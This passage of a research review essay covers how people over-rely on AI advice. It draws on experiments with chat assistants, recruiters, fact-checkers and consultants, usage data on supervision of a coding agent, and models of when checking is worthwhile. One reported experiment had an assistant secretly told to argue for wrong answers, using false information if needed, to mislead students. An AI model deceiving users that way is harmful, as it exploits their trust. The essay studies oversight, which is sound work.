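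People don't reliably adjust in this way. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment with a warning system that was right 70% of the time. Participants who faced higher risks trusted it more, particularly when they were busy. A demanding workload leaves less attention for checking, and *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The flight simulator also had a competing task, since participants had to keep a hand on the joystick throughout.

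Tasks also differ in how easily users can check an answer. One experiment in the review found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than rejecting a false alarm, which shows them where to look. In another, people under time pressure resisted wrong suggestions better on spatial-reasoning puzzles, perhaps because they could work through the logic themselves.

Self-confidence pushes people towards their own answer, which helps only if that answer is good. The radiologists in Moehring's study judged the quality of their own evidence about correctly but undervalued the AI's, whereas fact-checkers in a companion experiment mainly overrated themselves. In the electrocardiogram study, confidence predicted accuracy among the cardiology fellows, but confident non-specialists were still easily misled. People's stated opinions of a tool are an even poorer guide to how much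 they rely on it. Radiologists in one experiment rated advice as worse when it was labeled as coming from AI, but still followed it.

Over-reliance also depends on whether people see the AI's answer before or after forming their own. Romeo and Conti report that physicians who saw the AI's answer first were more accurate overall, but wrong advice influenced them more. Those who made their own assessment first sometimes clung to it, or trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them. A second experiment also found that people were more likely to follow wrong advice if they saw it before forming a view. This complicates measurement, because the definition of over-reliance that Guo and colleagues use requires the user to answer first. An experiment that asks for this initial answer may find less over-reliance than the same people would show at work, where the tool's answer is often already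 on the screen.

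## Are new users the ones who over-rely most?

Most experiments on over-reliance test people once, so they can't show whether it mainly affects beginners. The evidence that knowledge of AI protects people is weak. Experience seems to help, but mainly when people find out which of the AI's answers were wrong.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected over-reliance to rise and then fall as people learn more about AI, rather than decline steadily. People who know nothing about AI would distrust it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would settle on a sensible level of trust in between. Horowitz and Kahn based this on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a superficial grasp of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

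They tested the idea in 2022 on about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, based on features such as wing shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer in each of ten rounds. In most of these rounds, they then saw advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

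They also scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, based on two quiz questions, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI applications. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching answers rose from 20% at the lowest score to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest score. People at the peak switched about once more in every 20 rounds than people with no background. This effect is modest, but larger than the effect of describing the AI as extensively tested instead of still in training, which raised switching by less than 2 percentage points.

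The curve also gives less support to the idea of a beginner's problem than it seems to. In the statistical model behind these figures, a background score of *x* changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by:

1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This expression is largest when *x* is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31, so on this estimate most people were on the rising part of the curve. The 16% corresponds to a score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest score anyone had, 0.86, the formula gives about 19%, almost the same as for someone with no background. The raw averages peak much earlier, near the average score of 0.22, so who counts as most susceptible depends on the method.

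Switching includes changing to right answers, so it is not the same as over-reliance either. Everyone in the experiment was new to this adviser, so the score measures general knowledge of AI, not experience with the tool. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time. Someone who can program probably differs in many ways from someone who has barely heard of AI, and the second person might not behave like the first after learning more.

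### West Point cadets

In a follow-up that looked directly at wrong advice, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a visual guide, cadets followed its advice to switch to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, and the public did so 9.0% of the time. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice only, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, AI background, and attitudes toward AI.

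The cadets had much more background in AI, with an average score of 0.41 against the comparison group's 0.25. All cadets receive some instruction in working with AI, and Kahn and colleagues think this training probably made them more discerning, though they say they can't prove it. Many other factors could explain the difference. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were at an American academy, whereas the comparison group came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before chat assistants became common.

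Cadets were also far better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. People who can identify the aircraft themselves need advice less. The adjustment for practice scores should remove part of this difference, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

Once the researchers accounted for whether participants were cadets, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. This counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets, but it doesn't refute the earlier curve, because the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship.

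Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These figures probably don't measure under-reliance, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A participant who was right, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. The researchers say they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the analysis includes 1,592 rounds. That is about how many there would be without any filtering, since 702 people each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in 45% of them, or about 1,580 rounds. The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, since they count only people who switched.

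### Five conversations, with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens as people get to know a tool, which neither of these studies shows. It reports four preregistered experiments, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

In the first three experiments, students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a chat assistant based on GPT-4.5 and answered again. The researchers had secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with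 the student, which showed how much its earlier record mattered. The instructions warned all students that the assistant might be wrong.

Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Model always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
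|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student confident and right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

In the second row, students without feedback followed a model that had just been wrong four times in a row as readily as one that had been right four times. But these students were unsure of their own answers, and the model was right about half the time in the fifth conversation, so following it was not always a mistake.

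Experiment 3 was a harder test because it used the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The model always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who gave way accepted an error. The researchers also assigned feedback at random, whereas the first two experiments had taken place at different times. The model's record made a large difference with feedback, but the gap between 38% and 48% without feedback could easily be due to chance.

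It may seem odd that 67% of students with feedback abandoned a correct answer they were almost certain of. But they had just learned that two of their four other confident answers were wrong, while the model had been right all four times. Suppose a student starts with no idea how accurate the model is. A standard rule for estimating a success rate from a few cases is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives:

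(4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 83%

The student's own confident answers had been right only half the time, so following the model was the better choice. Under the same rule, a model that was wrong four times has a 17% chance of being right next time, and 21% of students followed such a model. By this estimate, students with feedback were fairly well calibrated, which made them easy to mislead when a good model finally made a mistake.

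### Trust that starts high

New users did rely heavily on the model. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, before the model had a track record, students who disagreed with it switched to its answer 84% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong, even though they had felt confident on these questions. The 57% rate fits well with the idea that over-reliance is a beginner's problem.

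How students responded in later conversations depended on feedback. In experiment 1, where students received feedback, the always-wrong model's success rate in changing their minds fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, while the always-right model's rose from 80% to 95%. In experiment 2, without feedback, no group changed systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly begin with high trust and lose it when they see evidence of error, rather than starting out wary and gaining trust.

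Their last experiment suggests that a good record can also increase reliance. It compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using a broader group of adults recruited online, all of whom received feedback. In first conversations where the adviser disagreed, people gave way to the AI 83% of the time and to a human 50% of the time. After four right answers, the rates were 90% and 51%. The planned comparison found no significant rise for either, but it wasn't quite fair, because the advisers had argued for the correct answer more often in the first conversation than in the last. With that difference removed, a good record raised the rate at which people gave way to the AI from 74% to 90%. Another version of the analysis found only marginal evidence of a rise, so the effect of a good record is less certain than the effect of feedback.

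Students without feedback still noticed some errors. In the first four conversations of experiment 2, an always-right model persuaded them in 83% of disagreements and an always-wrong one in 53%. Afterwards, they also rated the always-right model as wrong less often than the always-wrong one. They could apparently recognize some poor arguments when they already had a firm view, but they didn't become more cautious about the next answer. Doubting one answer seems to be separate from lowering one's opinion of the tool, which only feedback reliably caused.

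Conversation itself made people easier to persuade. In experiment 3, 17% of students who saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no argument, changed their minds, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Someone who moves from software that displays a warning to a chat assistant may therefore need to learn a new kind of caution, even if they were experienced with the old tool.

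These percentages probably don't carry over to a workplace. Participants had only five short conversations with the model, which was instructed to persuade them, using false information if necessary. An ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend its mistakes, and an employer would soon get rid of one that was always wrong. Workers can also ask a colleague or look something up. The difference between people with and without feedback is much more reliable, because it appeared first across two experiments and then again under random assignment. Many jobs, including those of Penda's clinicians, are closer to the version without feedback.

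### Daily use and drifting attention

Records of ordinary use cover longer periods, but they rarely show how many errors people accept.

A small pilot at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Germany is typical. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff three times over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. The share using AI daily rose from 52.4% in the first survey to 95.7% in the last. AI's perceived reliability rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on an eight-point scale, then slipped to 4.9. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, participants got 47.8% of the answers right, but their confidence in their answers was 34.6 points higher.

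Daily use became almost universal in a group that still couldn't judge the hardest answers. It is impossible to say whether use had anything to do with this, because participants were volunteers from one campus, some left and others joined between surveys, and there was no comparison group. Hümmer and colleagues ran no tests of statistical significance. By a rough calculation from their figures, the 0.8-point rise in perceived reliability has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so even that rise may be little more than noise. They also asked participants how well they could verify answers but didn't test whether they could.

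Drivers offer a useful comparison because cameras can record what they do. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, and MIT researchers followed 20 volunteers who drove partially automated cars for about a month. Drivers whose cars could steer within a lane, but who still had to watch the road, became more likely to take their hands off the wheel as they got used to the system. In a later study by the institute, drivers learned to respond to attention warnings quickly enough to stop them escalating, and then often went back to what they had been doing. They had learned to satisfy the monitoring system, but not necessarily to recognize when the car might fail.

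These were small studies of a different kind of automation. A driver whose car stays in its lane for weeks gets constant feedback that all is well, and may never see the rare failure that requires attention. Feedback corrects over-reliance only if it includes some failures, which is a reason to be cautious about the lesson from Jones and colleagues.

### Experienced users of a coding agent

The largest body of evidence on how users' supervision changes comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it asks the user to approve each action. Users can turn on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

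According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's next stop.)

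Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent rather than a decline in supervision. New users inspect every step before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which is arguably a better use of their attention than approving every step.

The same figures are nearly as consistent with complacency. An experienced user on automatic approval may miss an error that a beginner would have caught at the approval prompt. Suppose that in 100 turns, a beginner interrupts 5 and refuses an action in another 10, while an experienced user interrupts 9 and never sees an approval prompt. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but intervenes in only 9 turns, compared with the beginner's 15. The published rates cover interruptions but not refusals, so they can't rule this out.

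Users also interrupt for reasons other than vigilance. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the mix is the same for experienced users, they interrupt to provide context or corrections in about 3 turns out of 100. That could be nearly all of the turns that need them or a small fraction, depending on how often the agent goes wrong.

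Other things were changing too. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some people are just changing a default setting they dislike. The agent was also improving. Among Anthropic's own staff, success on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Since the tool had improved, supervising it less may have been appropriate.

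The people with 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results the following February, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Dissatisfied people may already have left, as in Anthropic's comparison of newer and longer-standing Claude users.

A second dataset gives some support to the more favourable interpretation. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and rates how well each user understood the task. A typical instruction from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, and one from an expert about twelve. Experts' sessions reached a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, at least 28% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. When a session ran into trouble, experts still did so 15% of the time and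 novices 4%. People can evidently hand over more work and get better results.

But expertise in a task is not the same as experience with a tool. An accountant new to coding agents may catch a bookkeeping mistake that a frequent user with no knowledge of accounting may miss. The measure is also partly circular, because Claude assigned the ratings partly by looking at whether users corrected it. People who caught errors were therefore more likely to be rated as experts, which would make experts look better at recovering from trouble even if knowing the subject made no difference.

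Programmers also get unusually good feedback, because they can run the code and a failed test exposes many mistakes within seconds. This makes supervision after the fact a reasonable strategy. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift might be slower or look different where checking an answer takes as much expertise as producing it. A lawyer who stopped reading each paragraph of an AI-drafted contract would have no equivalent of a failed test, and might not discover a bad clause until a dispute arose years later.

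## Do people check less as the tool gets better?

Claude Code was improving while its users learned to supervise it less closely, so lighter supervision may have been sensible. But a tool can become more accurate and still leave more errors in the finished work if its users cut back enough on checking. The share of answers with an undetected error is:

(tool's error rate) × (share of errors that users miss)

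Suppose a tool's error rate halves twice, and each time its users catch a smaller share of the errors that remain:

| Stage | Error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 70% | 30% | 6% |
| Middle | 10% | 30% | 70% | 7% |
| Late | 5% | 20% | 80% | 4% |

After the first improvement, the tool makes half as many errors, but users miss more than twice as large a share of them, so slightly more get through. The second improvement helps because users were already missing most errors. Once they miss more than half, the share they miss can't double, so halving the error rate always leaves fewer undetected errors, even if users stop checking altogether. The risky time is earlier, when people who used to catch most errors start checking less.

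Harm also depends on how much work goes through the tool. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If better screening halves the agency's error rate while AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications, harmful approvals rise by 50% (3 × 0.5 = 1.5).

People seem to use a tool more when they see it fail less. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten diagrams drawn by an AI tool, of which one, three or five were wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the same error rates to continue should have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants may have bid low partly because they had to write the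 instructions themselves, but their bids also varied much less with the tool's accuracy than this calculation suggests.

### When it makes sense to stop checking

Let *c* be the cost of checking an answer, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. If the tool's error rate is *e*, a check prevents an average loss of *edL*. It is worth making when:

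*e* > *c* / (*dL*)

With *c* = 5, *d* = 0.8 and *L* = 100, the threshold is 5/80, or 6.25%. A user who can't tell good answers from doubtful ones should check every answer if the tool is wrong 10% of the time, and none if it is wrong 5% of the time.

Even this ideal user lets more errors through when the tool becomes good enough that they stop checking. At an error rate of 7%, they check every answer but miss a fifth of the errors, so 1.4% of answers contain an undetected error. At 6%, they stop checking, so 6% of answers do. Yet the total loss per answer falls from 6.4 (5 from checking and 1.4 from errors) to 6. A rise in undetected errors therefore does not by itself show that users have become careless.

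In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. People with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer, which is harder to justify than saving effort unless their attitude reflected the tool's real accuracy.

A reasonable decision to check less can become a mistake for several reasons. One is that severe errors may be too rare for a user to have seen any. Suppose one error in 100 costs 5,000 and the rest cost 50, so the average is about 100. A user who has seen only the smaller errors will set *L* at 50 and stop checking once the error rate falls below 12.5%, when they should keep checking until it falls to about 6.25%. At an error rate of 10%, this user has stopped checking, although a severe error still occurs about once in 1,000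 answers.

The person who checks may also bear only part of the loss from an error. If a clerk bears a tenth of it, *L* is 10 for the clerk and the threshold rises to 62.5%. The clerk would have no selfish reason to check even a tool that was wrong half the time.

Users can also misjudge accuracy. A tool that is right 95% of the time overall may be wrong 20% of the time on one kind of question, and a user who knows only the overall figure will skip checks worth making. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, a 2026 survey, found that some users verify an answer only if something looks suspicious. This saves effort but misses plausible errors, which may make up a larger share of the remaining errors as tools improve.

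Paying people to stay alert becomes more expensive as errors become rarer. Suppose an employer sees only whether the final answer was right, and pays a bonus for each right answer. A check earns the bonus only when it catches an error, so the bonus must exceed *c*/(*ed*) to make checking worthwhile. With the same costs as before, that is about 31 when the tool errs 20% of the time and 125 when it errs 5% of the time. A bonus of 125 is more than the error itself would cost, and somebody who never checked would still collect it on 95% of answers.

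Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder*, the paradox can lead a rational manager to delay adopting a better tool, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. Easier checks would reduce the problem, since halving *c* halves both the threshold and the necessary bonus.

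### What older automation showed

Psychologists worried about this long before language models. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation increases the need for skilled human judgement while leaving people to monitor passively, which they do badly (summarised in Qadir and Mumtaz, *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, 2026).

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports an early experiment on this question. Forty people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system watched for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about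 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing its failures.

This experiment suggests that people relax when a machine's performance is steady, whether it is good or poor. Readers often take it to show that people watch a better machine less, but its main comparison was between constant and varying reliability, and the constant group included people whose system was consistently poor.

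The effect also disappeared when monitoring was the only task, and people then detected failures very well, however reliable the system was. But *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed later studies and found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were making a diagnosis and the answer was complicated to verify. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group, so the review is better evidence that the bias occurs than of how large it is. Still, the finding fits the threshold, because complicated answers take more effort to check.

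### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), directly tested whether people put in less effort when the AI is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 applications for a software job purely on the applicants' mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tests adults' skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

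About a quarter of the recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or almost always, and they knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters got feedback on 12 practice applications, and those with an AI used it for the last eight. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they got no feedback.

Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent a second or two less, which could be chance, while those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more. The difference between the two AI groups therefore came mostly from extra time spent with the weaker AI. That extra time shrank within the hour, from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the main task to 7.8 in the second. Accuracy held up, so recruiters may simply have become more efficient.

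The evidence on accuracy is much weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the 85% AI and 75.4% with the 75% AI. The one-point gap between the two AI groups could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI had a clearer lead only on a ten-point score that also included their confidence, and that result was borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

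Some of the published averages are also hard to reconcile. Recruiters agreed with the 75%-accurate AI on about 53 applications in 100. If they accepted *w* of its 25 wrong recommendations, they were right on 53 − *w* applications where they agreed with it and 25 − *w* where they disagreed, or 78 − 2*w* in all. Their accuracy of 75.4% would make *w* about 1, meaning they caught about 24 of the AI's 25 errors. That is hard to believe of recruiters who were right only 72% of the time on their own, so the measure of agreement may not mean quite what it seems to.

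The economist Jason Collins draws a different lesson in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024). He points out that recruiters with the 85% AI would have been more than ten points more accurate if they had always followed it. Even those with the almost perfect AI were right only about 85% of the time, because they kept overruling it. He also notes that the instructions described the two imperfect AIs in different words, such as "a few mistakes" and "some mistakes", so the stated accuracy may not have caused the difference in behaviour. He expects the accuracy result would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the result about time.

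### Fact-checking with a language model

A much larger experiment with a language model also found that people make less effort when the AI seems reliable, but the drop in effort did not cancel the benefit of better advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the chance that each statement was true. The economists had adjusted these estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true.

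Participants could search the web before answering. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the model's estimated probability that it was true was 100% than when it was 50%. Following the threshold would produce roughly this pattern, since checking is more useful when the tool is more likely to be wrong.

In a second stage, 2,000 other people judged some statements with the model's estimates and some without. With the estimates, they spent about 4 seconds less on each statement but got 72.3% right, compared with 68.9% without them. The economists estimated that the reduced effort would have made people's own judgement, if they had ignored the model, less accurate by only about 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements that the model confidently rated false.

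This study varied one model's confidence from statement to statement, so it does not replicate the recruiter experiment, which compared a better tool with a worse one. It also made deciding when to check unusually easy. People learned the right answer after every statement, and the model gave dependable probabilities, which chat assistants rarely do. An employee whose assistant sounds equally sure of everything would find it harder to tell which answers don't need checking.

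### When a tool is good enough without checks

A better tool can reduce errors even if nobody checks it. The condition is that its error rate must be lower than the rate of undetected errors under the old arrangement:

new error rate < old error rate × share of old errors that users missed

In the opening example, 6% of answers contained an undetected error at the early stage. If users accept every answer, a tool that errs 5% of the time still improves on that rate, but one that errs 10% of the time is worse.

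This calculation ignores people who change right answers to wrong ones. Counting them can make the case for leaving a tool alone much stronger. The recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were wrong in about 26% of cases, compared with 15% for the AI alone.

Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which classified 86.4% of their statements correctly when it could search the web. They predict that people who saw its estimates but made every decision themselves would get only 83.0% right. Letting the model decide most cases and sending people the 13.9% where it was least certain would raise accuracy to 86.7%, barely above the model's accuracy alone. These predictions assume that people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, which the economists did not test.

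The condition also assumes that the amount of work and the harm done by an average error stay the same. If the 5% tool triples the number of answers, it will produce 15 unchecked errors for every 6 that got through before. Its error rate would have to be 2% or lower to avoid an increase. The same limit applies if the amount of work doesn't change but the average remaining error does three times as much harm, which could happen if developers fix a tool's trivial mistakes before its serious ones.

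## What does training achieve?

Until a tool is reliable enough to use without checking, somebody has to catch its errors, and many organisations hope that training will teach their staff to do this. Training can aim to make people use a tool more, produce better work with it, or recognise when it is wrong. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a course that doubles the use of a faulty tool achieves the first aim but may put more errors into the finished work.

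### Getting people to use the tool

About ten minutes of training may be enough to get more people to use AI. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an exam on spotting legal issues. They randomly assigned students to no AI, optional access to a language model, or optional access plus about ten minutes of training. The training raised the share who used the model from 26% to 41%. Trained students also scored 0.27 grade points higher, about a third of a letter grade, than students who had access without training (*p* = 0.027). Students with access but no training scored no better than students with no AI, and they wrote shorter answers.

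Chen and Bao estimate, with wide confidence intervals, that training worked mainly by bringing in new users rather than by making existing users better. But new users are unlikely to explain the whole gain. If only the 15 extra users in every 100 students benefited, each would have gained 1.8 grade points (0.27 / 0.15), or about two letter grades. If all 41 users benefited equally, each would have gained about 0.66 points. So either the training also helped students who would have used the model anyway, or chance inflated the result.

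Exam grades are a poor measure of over-reliance. A student who copied a false statement of law from the model could still get a higher grade if the model also pointed out two issues the student had missed.

A much larger trial also focuses on use. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) is a registered plan to randomise about 10,000 employees of a large European bank into four equal groups. One group would get short, specialised AI training, another emails encouraging use and suggesting applications, a third both, and the last neither. The main outcome is the number of messages each employee sends to OpenAI's tools. The investigators include staff of OpenAI and of the Spanish bank BBVA.

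The training and emails were due to run from 18 May to 14 June 2026, and the trial until 31 October. It doesn't seem to have published results yet. Quality of use is one of the trial's stated interests, but none of the registered outcomes measures whether anyone's work was right, so an employee who sends twice as many messages because the first answers were poor would count as a success.

### Helping people produce better work

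*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day experiment by Microsoft researchers at the clothing retailer Gap. They put 388 employees, all with Microsoft Copilot, in pairs and randomly assigned each pair to one of two programmes offering different kinds of guidance. One programme ran in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the guidance from those of the time of day.

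Each pair first had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the company. Morning pairs could work however they liked. Afternoon pairs had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. Only 71 of the 97 afternoon pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 in the morning, and their plans averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the morning pairs.

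Many pairs could not follow the routine. Of the 62 afternoon pairs that had a document and could be classified, 23 never managed to meet and 17 met but used Copilot separately. Even the 22 pairs that followed the routine averaged only 12.5 points.

The grading may have exaggerated the difference. A language model graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores, and the morning plans were much longer. Adjusting for length cut the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. Tiredness in the afternoon probably doesn't explain the rest. Farach and colleagues calculate that the effect of time of day would need to be about three times as large as the strongest found in earlier research to account for the original gap.

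For the second task, employees worked alone on a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. The morning group had learned about Copilot's features and basic prompting (how to word instructions). The afternoon group had learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", like a smart intern who needs context and feedback, and had practised improving its answers over several rounds. The afternoon group's documents averaged 18.1 points out of 20, compared with 17.3 for the morning group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.22).

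In the more favourable result, 77% of the afternoon documents got full marks, compared with 62% of the morning ones. But the researchers chose this measure after seeing that most documents had full marks. Also, only 87 of the 194 people in the afternoon group submitted a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the morning. When people who submitted nothing are included, 35% of the afternoon group and 39% of the morning group got full marks. Some people had left before the end of a long day, so this doesn't show that the training did harm, but it gives little reason to believe that the training helped.

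Guidance about the subject may be more useful than guidance about the tool. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) recruited 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and others could use anything except a language model. On the final exam, scored from 0 to 1, the ChatGPT group averaged 0.56 and the other group 0.48. More students dropped out of the group without language models (20 versus 9), which makes the comparison less reliable.

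Students with more AI interaction competence gained significantly more from ChatGPT, but students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan define this competence as the ability to write precise instructions, check the answers and improve them through further exchanges. However, they are inconsistent about how they measured it. They list it among the things students assessed in themselves, then say they inferred it from behaviour, so it is hard to tell whether skill or self-confidence predicted the gains.

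To help beginners in the ChatGPT group, the researchers also gave some of them a concept map, which listed the essential topics and a sensible order for studying them. These beginners averaged 0.45, compared with 0.38 for those without the map, though the evidence for a difference is weak (*p* between 0.05 and 0.10). Their scores were also less spread out, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 0.14 instead of 0.22. If scores followed a bell curve, about 21% of beginners without the map would score below 0.2, compared with 4% of those with it. Another group had to study four hours a day instead of three, and did no better.

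Students with low interaction competence seemed to benefit most from the map, although this evidence is weak too. The map showed them what to ask about, which is hard to know in an unfamiliar subject. Anand and Idan recommend that firms offer short training in AI interaction competence, but no group in their experiment received any.

Another trial, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), did test a way of prompting. It randomised 95 undergraduates to review construction engineering with lecture slides only, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a structured prompting framework. In a test without AI, students with the framework scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides only, which would move an average student to about the 80th percentile. Students with the assistant alone scored only 0.09 higher. Knowing the subject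 better should help users catch more of a tool's mistakes, but the test did not measure whether students could find errors in AI output.

### The consultants who learned to prompt

The best-known experiment on AI in consulting shows why better output is not enough. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group with the version of GPT-4 available in April 2023. The results first appeared in September 2023 and the model is long out of date, but few experiments since have tested prompting advice both on work that a model does well and on work that it gets wrong.

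About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, completing up to 18 tasks such as dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. The other half advised the head of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed to be enough, but details in the interviews changed the answer. If a consultant gave GPT-4 only the instructions and the materials, it would recommend the wrong brand.

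Each consultant first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work with no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 and an overview of prompting. The overview used videos and documents to explain and illustrate effective ways to use the model. Good work could count towards a consultant's bonus, so the consultants had reason to take the tasks seriously.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
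|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand task: right recommendation | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: coherence out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, the overview improved quality slightly, and the main analysis suggests that this was not just chance. On the brand task, consultants with GPT-4 were less likely to be right than those without it, and those who also had the overview did worst.

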